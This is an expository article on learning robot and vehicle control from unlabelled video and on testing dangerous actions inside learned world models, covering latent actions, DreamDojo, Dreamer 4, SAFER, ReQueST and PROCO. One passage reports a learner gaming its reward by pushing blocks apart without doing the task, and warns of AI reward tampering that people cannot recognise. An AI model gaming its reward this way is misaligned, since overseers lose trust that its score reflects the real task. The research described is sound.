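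Suppose the ceiling camera films a cart and a lorry moving independently in separate parts of the picture. The cart's movement has variance 1, the lorry's has variance 4, and the code is a single number. If the code records the cart's movement, the forward model reconstructs the cart perfectly but not the lorry, so the average squared error is 4. If it records the lorry's movement, the error is only 1, and any mixture gives an error in between. Training will therefore produce a code that records the lorry's movement and contains no information about what the cart's driver did. Adding labels afterwards cannot help, because a decoder can't recover the driver's commands from a number unrelated to them.

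A code of two numbers could hold both movements. But in Zhang and colleagues' simulations with these variances, the code included the outside movement whatever its length. When the outside movement had a variance of only 0.25, a code of the right length described the agent's actions well. Random noise spread evenly over the picture also did little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and doesn't change which one varies most.

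Action labels can help if researchers use them while training the code. The total error then also includes errors in predicting the labelled actions. In the example with a one-number code, recording the cart leaves a total error of 4 and recording the lorry leaves 1 + *w*, where *w* is the weight given to errors in the action. The code therefore records the cart instead of the lorry once *w* exceeds 3. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labelling 1% of the data was enough for training to succeed.

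Their analysis also reveals a problem with video of skilled drivers. If drivers always brake at the same distance from the edge, the forward model can predict the slowing from the cart's position alone, even if the code doesn't record the braking. The model then learns that carts slow down near the edge, as if the floor caused it. Zhang and colleagues recommend data from less predictable behaviour, but a well-run warehouse is unlikely to have such data from near its dock.

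### Moving backgrounds and a few labels

Nikulin and colleagues tested the problem with neural networks on four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, and recorded 5,000 expert runs for each. They then put moving videos in the background, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. LAPO did poorly under these conditions, worse than a policy trained only on the few available action labels.

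The researchers then changed LAPO in several ways. They let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, stopped training the forward model to reconstruct every pixel, and lengthened the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The code now contained about eight times as much usable information about the real actions, as measured by the error of a simple decoder. But it also encoded everything else in the scene, and the agents' scores only doubled.

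The largest improvement came from using the action labels earlier. All the methods had real actions for up to about 2.5% of the data, and most used them only to train the final decoder. When Nikulin and colleagues also used them to train the code, scores rose about fourfold on average, to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the score of an imitator trained on the fully labelled dataset.

Researchers have since tried to do without labels at this stage. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called MaskLAM. Someone draws a box around the robot in the first frame, and an existing image model then marks which pixels belong to the robot. MaskLAM counts reconstruction errors only in those pixels. In the dock example, a code for the cart would leave an error of 0 and a code for the lorry would leave an error of 1, so the model would learn to encode the cart.

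With moving backgrounds, MaskLAM averaged 0.36 on the four simulated bodies and LAPO averaged 0.08, where 1 is the expert's score. A method that used action labels to train the code reached 0.57. On ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, MaskLAM scored 0.83 and the method with labels scored 0.78. MaskLAM still needed labels to turn codes into commands, but about 2,000 labelled steps were nearly enough for the arm. All the distractions were synthetic, so the results may not hold in a busy warehouse.

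In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) instead split each scene into objects and train the code only on the relevant ones. They report that this recovers about half of the performance lost to distractions. The method also needs a few labelled runs to determine which objects are relevant. When Fechner and colleagues tested one version of it, it did well with the robot arm but scored lower than plain LAPO on the four simulated bodies.

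### Hazards that come from outside

The methods that find the driver's actions most reliably are designed to discard movement like that of a passing lorry. Such movement is a distraction for a robot that only has to walk or pick things up, but at a loading dock it may be the hazard. If the lorry pulls away while the cart is driving onto it, a gap opens under the cart's wheels.

The code should leave out the lorry, since the driver didn't move it, but the lorry may then also disappear from the rest of what the model learns. MaskLAM partly avoids this by removing the background only from the reconstruction error. Its models still receive the whole picture, so a policy could learn to copy drivers who brake when a lorry moves. But MaskLAM's forward model isn't trained to predict the lorry, so it can't be relied on to predict the gap. Inverse models trained on labels may discard even more. When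 Nikulin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original images from what such a model had retained, the background videos were missing.

Cleaning the data carries a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing clips with large outside disturbances, such as a shaking camera. In footage from a vehicle, the camera may be shaking because the vehicle has just hit something, so removing these clips could remove examples of collisions.

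Masking also assumes that the robot's actions explain how its own pixels move, which may not be true on a wet floor. A cart that slides sideways moves in the picture without any steering command, and the code will record the slide as though it were an action. A decoder might then translate it into a turn of the wheel. Fechner and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, in which a person on an escalator moves partly because the escalator does.

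The cart therefore needs a model of outside events as well as a code for its own actions. A crash predictor trained on the whole scene could supply part of that model. But the predictor and the action code together would still not be enough to determine whether braking helps once the lorry has begun to move, which requires a world model of the whole scene.

### A world model from 44,000 hours of human video

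In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind for robots that handle objects. They collected 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks in homes, shops, factories and elsewhere, crowdsourcing all but about 900 hours. Almost none of the video came with records of the people's movements, so the team trained a latent action model to compress the change between two frames into 32 numbers. They then trained a large video model to predict the next frames from the current frame and these numbers.

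First-person video suits latent actions better than ceiling-camera video. The camera moves with the wearer, whose hands often fill the picture, so the wearer's own actions probably cause most of the change between frames. Gao and colleagues found that the latent action codes mainly captured human actions and matched similar movements across different settings. They did not test what the codes capture when something strikes the wearer or the floor gives way.

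After this stage, DreamDojo cannot control or simulate a particular robot because it takes codes as input, not motor commands. The team replaces the layer that receives the codes and retrains the whole model on video of the target robot with its recorded commands. Even if this robot dataset is small and comes from only a few settings, the model can still make predictions about objects and places that appear only in the human video.

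The team compared several ways of using the human video by measuring how closely the predicted frames matched real ones when a humanoid robot handled unfamiliar objects. Pre-training the model to predict the video without any codes brought a small improvement on one test and none on another. Pre-training with latent actions brought at least three quarters of the improvement achieved with measured hand movements, which require special gloves or a headset. All the differences were small, at about half a decibel or less on a standard measure of image accuracy, but they support the view that a model learns more about the effects of actions when it has at least a stand-in for them.

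DreamDojo has two limits that matter for hazards. It simulates uncommon actions, such as slapping or fast waving, less well. It also often overestimated success rates when the team compared simulated and real attempts at packing fruit, although it ranked different versions of a control policy almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues attribute the overestimates to difficulty in generating subtle failures. A model that shows too little dropped fruit might also show too few falls from a dock, and a warehouse owner would need the actual rate of falls as well as the ranking of policies.

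### When the learner has a different body

Even a perfect account of what a person did would not give a robot the commands for its own body. A robot's hand may have two fingers instead of five, and some robots, such as carts, have no hands. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests how far video can help despite these differences. Its model, DreamZero, predicts future video and the robot's actions together. On nine tasks missing from the model's training data, such as untying shoelaces, a two-armed robot made 38.3% of the possible progress on average.

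The team then trained DreamZero further on 12 minutes of video of people doing the same nine tasks, without action labels. The model learned only to predict video from this footage, while also training on the robot's usual data with actions. Average progress rose to 54.3%. Using 20 minutes of video from a different two-armed robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors were between 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether human or robot video works better, and even the improvement is uncertain.

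In another test, DreamZero learned to control a new robot from about 30 minutes of that robot's own data, including its commands. The old and new robots both had two arms with simple grippers, which made the transfer easier. Nikulin and colleagues had less success with bodies that differed more. They trained a code on three of their simulated bodies and adapted it with labelled data from the fourth, but this worked no better than training on the labelled data alone.

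Ye and colleagues expect human-like robots to benefit most from human video, although their many joints make the link between video and commands harder to learn. Footage of people walking and carrying boxes would help a pallet cart less than footage of other carts.

A different body also changes which situations are dangerous. In the earlier example of a platform divided into cells, a cart at speed 3 needs 3 free cells to stop. A person walking at the same speed might need only 1. With 2 free cells left, the person can stop easily, but the cart is already in a dead end. Years of footage of people at the dock would therefore show many of them calmly walking so close to the edge that the cart, at the same speed, would fall.

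To correct for this, the cart needs some data from its own body, but that data need not include any falls. A human driver could record half an hour of video and commands on an empty stretch of floor far from the dock. The cart could learn from these recordings how its steering and brakes change its motion, and so how much room it needs to stop. The driver would have to include heavy loads, hard braking and a wet patch, because gentle driving on a dry floor doesn't show how far a loaded cart slides.

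## Testing dangerous actions inside a learned world model

A world model trained on both the cart's own driving data and years of dock video could predict what the cart would see after taking a given action. The cart could then learn what happens if it brakes late beside the edge without having to do it.

To use such a model, the cart proposes many sequences of actions, predicts what would follow each one (a rollout), and scores each rollout for progress and harm. It then carries out the start of the best sequence, observes where it ended up, and repeats the process.

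In the earlier example of a platform divided into cells, a cart at speed 3 with 3 free cells ahead can brake, keep its speed or speed up at each step, which gives 27 possible sequences of three actions. With perfect predictions, 26 of them end in a fall, and one, braking three times, leaves the cart standing on the last cell. The rollout has to extend far enough ahead, because after one step at speed 3 the cart would still be on the platform, and a one-step rollout would miss the later fall.

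Some agents consult the model only during training. They practise inside it, and the policy they learn then acts without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, point out that such a policy can still carry the model's biases. Either way, the claim that imagined trials can replace dangerous real ones rests on four premises:

- The predictions change correctly when the proposed action changes.
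- They are accurate for dangerous actions as well as ordinary ones.
- The scorer recognises harm in a predicted future.
- The search for the best-scoring action does not pick out the model's errors.

If any of these is false, the cart may drive off the dock after predicting that it would stop.

### Whether predictions follow the proposed action

A model can produce a convincing future that has little to do with the action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested for this by having a person play Minecraft inside several learned models of the game, which generated each new picture in response to the mouse and keyboard. In one model, Oasis, large structures that the player had never built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. The player completed 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4, the paper's own model.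 A warehouse model with the same fault might show the cart stopping at the edge because carts in the recordings usually stop there, whatever action is being tested.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play. To test how many of those hours needed records of the player's actions, Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but with actions for only part of it. Dreamer 4 treats the missing actions as unknown, whereas latent-action methods guess them. The researchers scored its predictions on a scale from 0% for a model trained without any actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With actions for 10 hours, the model reached 53% on one standard measure of image accuracy and 75% on another. With actions for 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%.

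In a further test, the model was trained on video from all three of the game's dimensions but on actions from only the main one. It reached 76% and 80% in the other two, which look very different. This supports the plan of recording the cart's commands on an empty floor and learning about the dock from video. But both measures compare whole pictures from ordinary play, so a model could score well and still mispredict the last half-metre of a stop.

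The researchers then trained an agent inside the model to find diamonds, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The agent never played the real game during training. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%. An agent built on a large pretrained vision-language model and trained to copy the recorded players made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's predecessor, DreamerV3 (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023), found diamonds in every training run but learned from 100 million steps in the game itself.

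Dreamer 4 therefore shows that imagined practice can improve on copying, even in a very long task. It provides little evidence about safety, because the scores measure progress and a failed attempt in a game does no harm. Training also penalised the agent for departing from the recorded players' behaviour, which probably kept it away from many actions whose results the model could not have predicted reliably.

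### Whether predictions are accurate for dangerous actions

Poor coverage affects world models too. Wang and colleagues note that a model has to extrapolate the results of any action missing from its data, such as braking late at the dock. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for self-driving cars. A planner that keeps to well-recorded actions can hardly do better than the recorded drivers, but one that tries other actions depends on the model's least reliable predictions.

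Large video models bring knowledge learned elsewhere, but they also introduce errors. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models still generate objects that appear, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways. If a pedestrian vanishes from a rollout, the path looks clear. DreamDojo often overestimated success, and a model trained mostly on good outcomes may likewise predict a safe ending for a dangerous action. To avoid such overestimates, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's predictions on an unselected sample of play, not on the sequences in which players had completed a task.

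Errors also build up over a rollout, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Short rollouts limit this buildup, but they miss anything that happens later, including a fall that was already unavoidable when the rollout stopped.

Wang and colleagues call a model's error decision-critical if it changes which plans look feasible or which one looks safest. Suppose the model underestimates the cart's stopping distance by one cell. This makes no difference in the middle of a long aisle. But at speed 3 with 2 free cells ahead, the cart can no longer stop in time, and the model predicts that it can if it brakes immediately. A model's average accuracy doesn't show how many of its errors are decision-critical, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which accuracy at predicting the next step was not reliably associated with better control.

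### Asking people to judge imagined accidents

Even a perfect prediction of a fall is useless unless the scorer marks it as bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed to teach the scorer by asking people about events that have not happened. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment and then composes four kinds of imagined run:

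- runs whose score is most uncertain, measured by the disagreement between several scorers;
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the scorer mistakes for good;
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger that ordinary practice would seldom produce;
- runs that differ most from those already judged.

A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the scorer retrains on the labels. This cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and the agent acts only after that.

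Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST's scorer learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting any, and the agent then never entered the trap. Agents that requested feedback only on states they had reached in training never learned about the trap, and they failed in 75% of the tests.

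The test simplified the problem in two ways. A program that knew the right answers replaced the human judges. ReQueST could also place the imagined agent anywhere on this map without predicting how it would get there, so the test evaluated the scorer and not the world model. The method generally trains its world model on random exploration, which may itself visit unsafe states.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) removed these shortcuts. Twenty contractors explored a simulated arena for 160 hours, with apples to collect and open edges to fall from, and were told to avoid the edges. A world model trained on their recordings learned to predict the view from inside the arena. Over another 10 hours, contractors judged 700 short clips generated by the model. For each clip they drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped below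 zero near an edge. To act, the agent compared 128 random plans of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one and planned again.

Even in the best case, an ordinary reinforcement learner fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors. But the ReQueST agent did worse at the task, collecting two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

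Rahtz and colleagues then discarded every recording with a fall, trained a new world model on the rest and collected new judgements. The agent's safety in use did not change significantly. This is the most encouraging result for a warehouse whose drivers have never fallen off the dock. The model probably didn't need to predict a fall, because people had already marked the floor near the edge as bad.

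Some hazards give no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. Their scorer also judged one image at a time, and a single image doesn't show how fast a vehicle is moving. With 2 free cells left, a cart at speed 1 is safe and a cart at speed 3 is in a dead end, but the two images could be identical. The scorer could tell the carts apart only if the world model correctly predicted where each would be a moment later.

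The judges must also be able to recognise the harm. In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward the agent received. The ordinary learner kept its reward high by pushing the blocks apart, and hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent did the task because people had marked contact with the blocks as unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards that people can't recognise.

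Researchers could in principle also use the learned model to check a finished agent before releasing it. Rahtz and colleagues report that their models weren't good enough for this, because the predictions didn't stay coherent over a whole episode or closely match the real arena.

### How a search picks out the model's errors

Suppose the cart compares 100 manoeuvres, each with a true accident risk of 10%. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. No single estimate is biased. But the lowest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the manoeuvre that looks safest appears to have a risk of

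10 − 2.5 × 3 = 2.5%.

Its true risk is still 10%. A wider search makes the illusion stronger.

| Manoeuvres compared | Average apparent risk of the one chosen | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

So far the cart is only overconfident, because every manoeuvre is equally risky. That changes if one of the 100 manoeuvres is a plain stop with a true risk of 5%. The model estimates this risk exactly, because drivers have often stopped there. In about 99% of cases, at least one of the other 99 manoeuvres will look safer than the stop, and the cart will double its risk by choosing one of them.

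Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this, known as the optimizer's curse. Let *J* be the model's score for a plan and *J*\* its true score. The planner chooses *â*, the plan with the highest *J*, while *a*\* is truly the best plan. By definition, *J*(*â*) is at least *J*(*a*\*). If the estimate for each individual plan is right on average, then the average of *J*(*a*\*) is *J*\*(*a*\*), and so

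E[*J*(*â*) − *J*\*(*â*)] ≥ E[*J*\*(*a*\*) − *J*\*(*â*)] ≥ 0.

On average, the planner overrates its choice by at least as much as it loses by missing the best plan. In the example with the stop, it overrates its choice by about 7.5 points and loses about 5. Q-learning overrates unrecorded actions for the same reason.

Offline methods that use a world model counter this with a form of pessimism. MOPO, a well-known example from 2020, replaces the predicted reward *r̂* with

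*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r̂*(*s*, *a*) − λ *u*(*s*, *a*),

where *u* estimates how wrong the model may be about action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, let *u* be 3 points for the untested manoeuvres and 0 for the stop. With λ = 2, each untested manoeuvre looks 6 points riskier than its estimate, and the cart prefers one to the stop only about 1% of the time. A larger λ would make this rarer still, but would also rule out more of the new manoeuvres that are really safe.

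The penalty works only if *u* is high where the model is wrong. A common way to estimate *u* is to train several models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Suppose the error of model *i* is *b* + *e*_*i*, where *b* is the part that all the models share. Their disagreement depends only on the differences between the *e*_*i*, because *b* cancels out. If all the models learned from the same recordings of a dry floor, they may all predict that the cart can stop within 3 cells, when the newly waxed floor requires 4. Because they agree, the penalty is close to zero even though the prediction is wrong.

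Wang and colleagues likewise warn that components that share data or representations can fail together. They cite work in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to impair an agent's performance. They add that estimates can be reliable on average but unreliable for the plans a search selects, because the search favours those the model rates highest.

### Foreseeing crashes in a driving simulator

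Qu and colleagues tried to reduce the errors themselves by training the model on many failures. They staged all the failures in driving simulators, mainly CARLA, so none of the training collisions happened on a road. The main dataset contains 30,566 collisions. Thirteen partly trained driving programs with random disturbances to their controls caused about 94% of them. In other runs, a script made an expert program brake late, but only where it could still have stopped in time. At every step, the dataset also records what the expert would have done.

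SAFER considers 270 candidate plans every tenth of a second and predicts 1.6 seconds ahead in 16 steps. It scores each plan by taking the expected reward and subtracting 50 times the predicted probability that a collision has happened by each step, averaged over the 16 steps. A crash predicted with certainty at the first step lowers the score by 50 points, one at the ninth step by 25, and one at the last step by about 3. The expected reward also falls when the model predicts a crash, but the subtracted penalty is smallest for the latest crashes, which leave the most time to react.

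The scorer also needed a correction. In driving records, drivers tend to brake hard in dangerous moments, so a scorer can learn that braking raises the risk of a crash. Qu and colleagues penalised the scorer whenever extra braking increased the predicted risk. They dropped this penalty for later training in a second simulator, where the traffic behind doesn't react and braking can cause a rear-end collision.

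To measure how early the model predicts a crash, they replayed 450 recorded collisions, 150 of each type, and gave the model the actions the driver went on to take. The table shows how often the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 50%. The middle column is for a collision within 1.6 seconds, and the right-hand column is for a collision by the time it actually happened.

| Collision with | Foreseen within 1.6 seconds, during the last second | Foreseen by the actual moment of impact |
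|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 97–100% | 73% at 1.6 seconds before, 90% at 0.1 seconds |
| Pedestrians | 95–97% | 51–61% |
| Other objects, or unclear | 91–95% | 31–57% |

The model therefore predicted nearly all of these crashes but often timed them too late. It raised no false alarms in 150 stretches of driving without a collision. All the replayed events came from its training data, however, so the results don't show how well it would predict new crashes.

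The model predicted 95% of other drivers' crashes, but it predicted the system's own crashes far less often. In 228 test drives, the finished system had 68 collisions while moving. The predicted probability rose above 50% in the last 1.6 seconds before only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, because the planner avoids plans that the model rates as dangerous, so the remaining crashes are mostly those the model missed.

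Planning still made driving safer once the system penalized collisions separately. The table shows events per 100 kilometres as Qu and colleagues added each part of the system.

| Version | Pedestrians hit | Vehicles hit | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 19.5 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Planning, no collision penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| Planning with the penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.3 |
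| With practice of its own | 8.8 | 20.6 | 1.3 |
| With more pedestrian data | 5.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

Planning without the penalty was no safer than copying the expert, and the system ran more than four times as many red lights. Adding the penalty cut pedestrian collisions by more than a third. Much of the later improvement came after the system drove for about 28 hours in the simulator and learned from the results, so it was no longer learning only from observation. That practice did not raise the overall driving score in two towns where the system had never driven.

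Qu and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 on the same recordings, without letting it practise driving. It hit 1.1 pedestrians and 17.1 vehicles per 100 kilometres, and its overall driving score did not differ significantly from SAFER's. The recorded failures may therefore have contributed more to SAFER's performance than its way of planning did. Even the final version of SAFER had a collision about every 4.5 kilometres, and it drove with an exact overhead map of nearby road users, which no real car has.

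### From a wrong prediction to an accident

An error in any part of the loop can pass through the other parts and affect how the robot moves. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal record loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the command leaves too little time to stop. The data from the accident may then be used in the next round of training. The collision alone isn't enough to identify which part failed first. The scorer may have misjudged correct predictions, or the brakes may have been too slow to carry out a sound plan. Wang and colleagues trace each failure to the earliest part that went wrong, or leave the cause open when the evidence doesn't identify that part.

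Few studies appear to follow an error from prediction to consequence. Research on MOPO and related methods shows that poor data coverage makes models and agents worse at their tasks, but it doesn't show that any dataset covers rare hazards, or how often accidents would happen in use. Studies also haven't established that uncertainty estimates are reliable for rare hazards, and no one has measured how often an out-of-date memory of a scene leads to real harm. Before trusting a planner beside the dock, the owner would need to compare the risks it predicts for the manoeuvres it chooses there with how often those manoeuvres actually go wrong.

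## Records from which the accidents are missing

A warehouse with careful drivers may have years of recordings that show no falls. The accidents may be missing because they are rare, because drivers avoid them, or because somebody stops the cart in time.

If falls are merely rare, a long enough log will contain some. At one fall in 100,000 passes, a log of 10,000 passes has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a log of a million will probably contain several.

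Recording more driving helps much less when drivers avoid the danger. A driver who slows down early and keeps two metres from the edge will probably do the same next year, so the log will still lack the situations in which a fall begins. However, a learner can draw conclusions from the driver's recorded detours.

When somebody steps in to prevent an accident, the log shows only how it began. Xue and colleagues describe people who halt a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last entry shows no collision, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. On the platform divided into cells, a supervisor with an emergency stop might halt a cart at speed 3 with 2 free cells. The log records a cost of 0 for this state, although the cart's own brakes could not have prevented a fall.

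Avoiding danger and stopping in time both cause survivorship bias, which occurs when a record mostly includes dangerous situations that ended well. Rarity alone doesn't cause this bias, because even if a log contains few accidents, their proportion is right on average.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose drivers have passed the dock edge 1,000 times without a fall. If each pass independently carries a probability *p* of a fall, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000. At *p* = 0.003 this is

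0.997^1000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05.

A risk above 0.3% per pass would therefore have produced at least one fall in more than 95% of such logs, so 0.3% is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For *n* clean passes, the upper limit is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A 0.3% limit gives weak assurance, because a cart that fell at that rate and passed the edge 100 times a day would fall about twice a week. To lower the limit to one fall in a million passes, the owner would need three million clean passes, which would take about 82 years at 100 passes a day. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that researchers may want a confidence level other than 95%. At 99%, the limit for 1,000 clean passes rises to about 0.46%.

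Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. At the dock, a log that counts only completed falls would leave out the times a wheel slipped over the edge and came back.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 50 of the 1,000 passes were on a wet floor, the limit for wet passes is 6%. If no driver ever braked late, the log sets no limit on the risk of braking late.

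For the same reason, the 0.3% covers only passes made as carefully as the recorded ones. It doesn't apply to a cart that keeps half a metre from the edge, where the drivers kept two. The record may show no falls because the edge is harmless or because the drivers were careful, and the count alone can't show which.

### World models that predict safe endings

A world model trained on records without accidents may learn that dangerous situations end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. The researchers started each prediction about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before the impact. They gave each model the picture at that moment and the path that the camera car went on to take, but not what other road users would do. People then judged whether each predicted video showed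 a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

Half a second before the impact, the existing driving models Vista and GEM predicted the collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, while the researchers' own "neutral world model" predicted it in 86%. Vista and GEM improved as the impact approached, but they did poorly from all four starting points, so the difficulty of predicting far ahead can't fully explain their failures.

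The neutral model had learned from 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, 6,194 of which showed crashes. The researchers repeated clips that included turns to balance the data, and crashes then made up 41% of the training samples, a far higher share than in real traffic. The accident videos had no measurements of the car's movements, so the researchers estimated each car's path from the pictures. They also gave extra weight to errors in parts of the picture containing other road users, because a pedestrian may fill very few pixels and an ordinary error measure mostly reflects the background.

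Vista and GEM left out the crashes in four ways. Most often, the camera car didn't follow the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down before the conflict. In other videos, the vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two errors accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining failures, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. In one scene, a van crossed in front of the camera car. The van disappeared from Vista's video, and the camera car stopped in GEM's. GEM had not followed the proposed action, so a planner relying on its prediction could wrongly conclude that it was safe to keep going.

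Despite training on so many crashes, the models predicted few false collisions. On 50 collision-free clips from the accident collection, the neutral model predicted a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the other two. On 100 clips of routine driving from the other dataset, no model exceeded 1%. These samples are small, and even 1% could be too high in use. At that rate, a planner that checked its path ten times a second would get a false collision prediction about every ten seconds.

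The accident videos may not explain the whole improvement. The neutral model had also trained on other footage from the collection used in the crash test and had a different training objective. In addition, the path supplied to the models continued past the impact. A car that has just crashed may stop or turn abruptly, and the neutral model could have learned to treat such a path as a sign of a collision. A planner's proposed path would not contain this clue.

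### Choosing a path and stopping for a dummy

The researchers' tests of decision-making avoid the problem with the path, because the models had to compare proposed paths. In 200 scenes from a driving benchmark called NAVSIM, two driving programs had each proposed a path, and only one of the two was good. Each world model generated a video for both paths, and a scoring program rated the videos by

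*S* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*C*) / 12.

*T* measures how long the car stays at least a metre from other road users, *P* measures suitable progress and *C* measures comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *S* is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre of the car. If that happens *t* seconds into the four-second video, *S* is 0.5 × *t*/4, which gives 0.25 at two seconds.

The paths chosen with Vista averaged 0.637 on the benchmark, and those chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. In every scene, one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2, so these averages imply that the neutral model led to the better path in roughly four scenes out of five, and Vista in about three out of five.

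The researchers then used recordings from an electric van on a controlled route in Wisconsin. In six trials, they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle and sometimes with snow on the ground. They picked ten frames from each trial, five before the crossing and five during it. The scoring program chose between continuing and braking for each frame, and the human driver's action counted as correct.

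| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral model | 90% | 100% |

The neutral model's three errors all came in the last frame before the dummy began to move, and they led to braking too early. Vista's errors led to driving on towards the dummy. Neither model had trained on data from the van, so this is encouraging evidence that the neutral model works with an unfamiliar camera.

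The test is small, however. Its 30 frames show only six crossings, with five frames of each. By the rule of three, no misses in 30 independent frames would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, but six successes in six independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The researchers also chose the frames by hand, and the van moved at only about 2 to 4 metres a second with a person driving throughout. The neutral model couldn't have driven the van, because it needs about 23 seconds to generate one video. It also relies on a single front camera, so it can't anticipate anything that approaches from outside the picture.

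### Describing the danger in words

A warehouse owner may have no videos of accidents but can still describe one. PROCO, a method from Xue and colleagues, combines a written safety rule with a world model that can learn from safe steps alone.

Xue and colleagues instruct the language model that writes the cost function to mark states close to the danger as unsafe too. In one task, the rule was to stay more than 0.3 metres from a hazard and not to touch any pillar. The model's first cost function set the limits at 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, which marked 2% of the safe data as unsafe. Xue and colleagues wanted 10% to 30%, so they asked for more caution. The next version, with limits of 0.6 and 0.75 metres, marked 40%. They accepted a third version, with limits of 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

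The wider limits matter because PROCO predicted only one step ahead in the experiments, to keep prediction errors small. Suppose a supervisor halts a cart that is moving at speed 3 with 2 free cells ahead. After one step of braking, the cart would be on the last cell at speed 2, still on the platform but about to fall. A cost function that marked only falls would therefore not identify the starting state as dangerous. One that also marked the last cell would, but it would also mark a cart that had stopped safely there.

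PROCO uses five models of the machine's motion and takes the most dangerous of their predictions. It adds the predicted accidents to the data that a method such as FISOR uses to learn which states make an accident unavoidable. The policy still learns only from logged actions.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks. They started with logs of runs that broke the safety rules to varying degrees, then removed all the unsafe data. The remaining data still include the lead-up to many accidents, as if somebody had always stopped the machine in time. Logs from careful drivers would include far fewer of these near-accidents.

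| Method | Mean cost (limit 1) | Tasks within the limit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.44 | 0 of 17 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.60 | 15 of 17 | 0.14 |

With no recorded accidents to learn from, FISOR optimized for reward and caused more harm than plain imitation. PROCO corrected this but lost most of the reward. On six of the 17 tasks, its reward was 0.03 or less, on a scale where 0 is the lowest in the data and 1 is the highest. Low harm with so little reward doesn't show that a method can do the task safely, because a system that did nothing would also avoid accidents.

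PROCO was still needed when the data included a few accidents. When Xue and colleagues put back 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's mean cost was still about 7. When they restored all of it, PROCO still made the policy safer but lowered its reward.

PROCO did not work entirely without accidents either. For each task, Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples to test the cost function, which was supposed to recognise all of them. In a walking task with a speed limit, the first version recognised 98. It applied the rule correctly, but the robot's readings gave only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot could exceed the limit within a step. In response, the language model widened the safety margin twice, from 5% to 10% and then to 15%. Across all the tasks, mean cost was 1.45 without this feedback and 0.60 with up to ten rounds of it.

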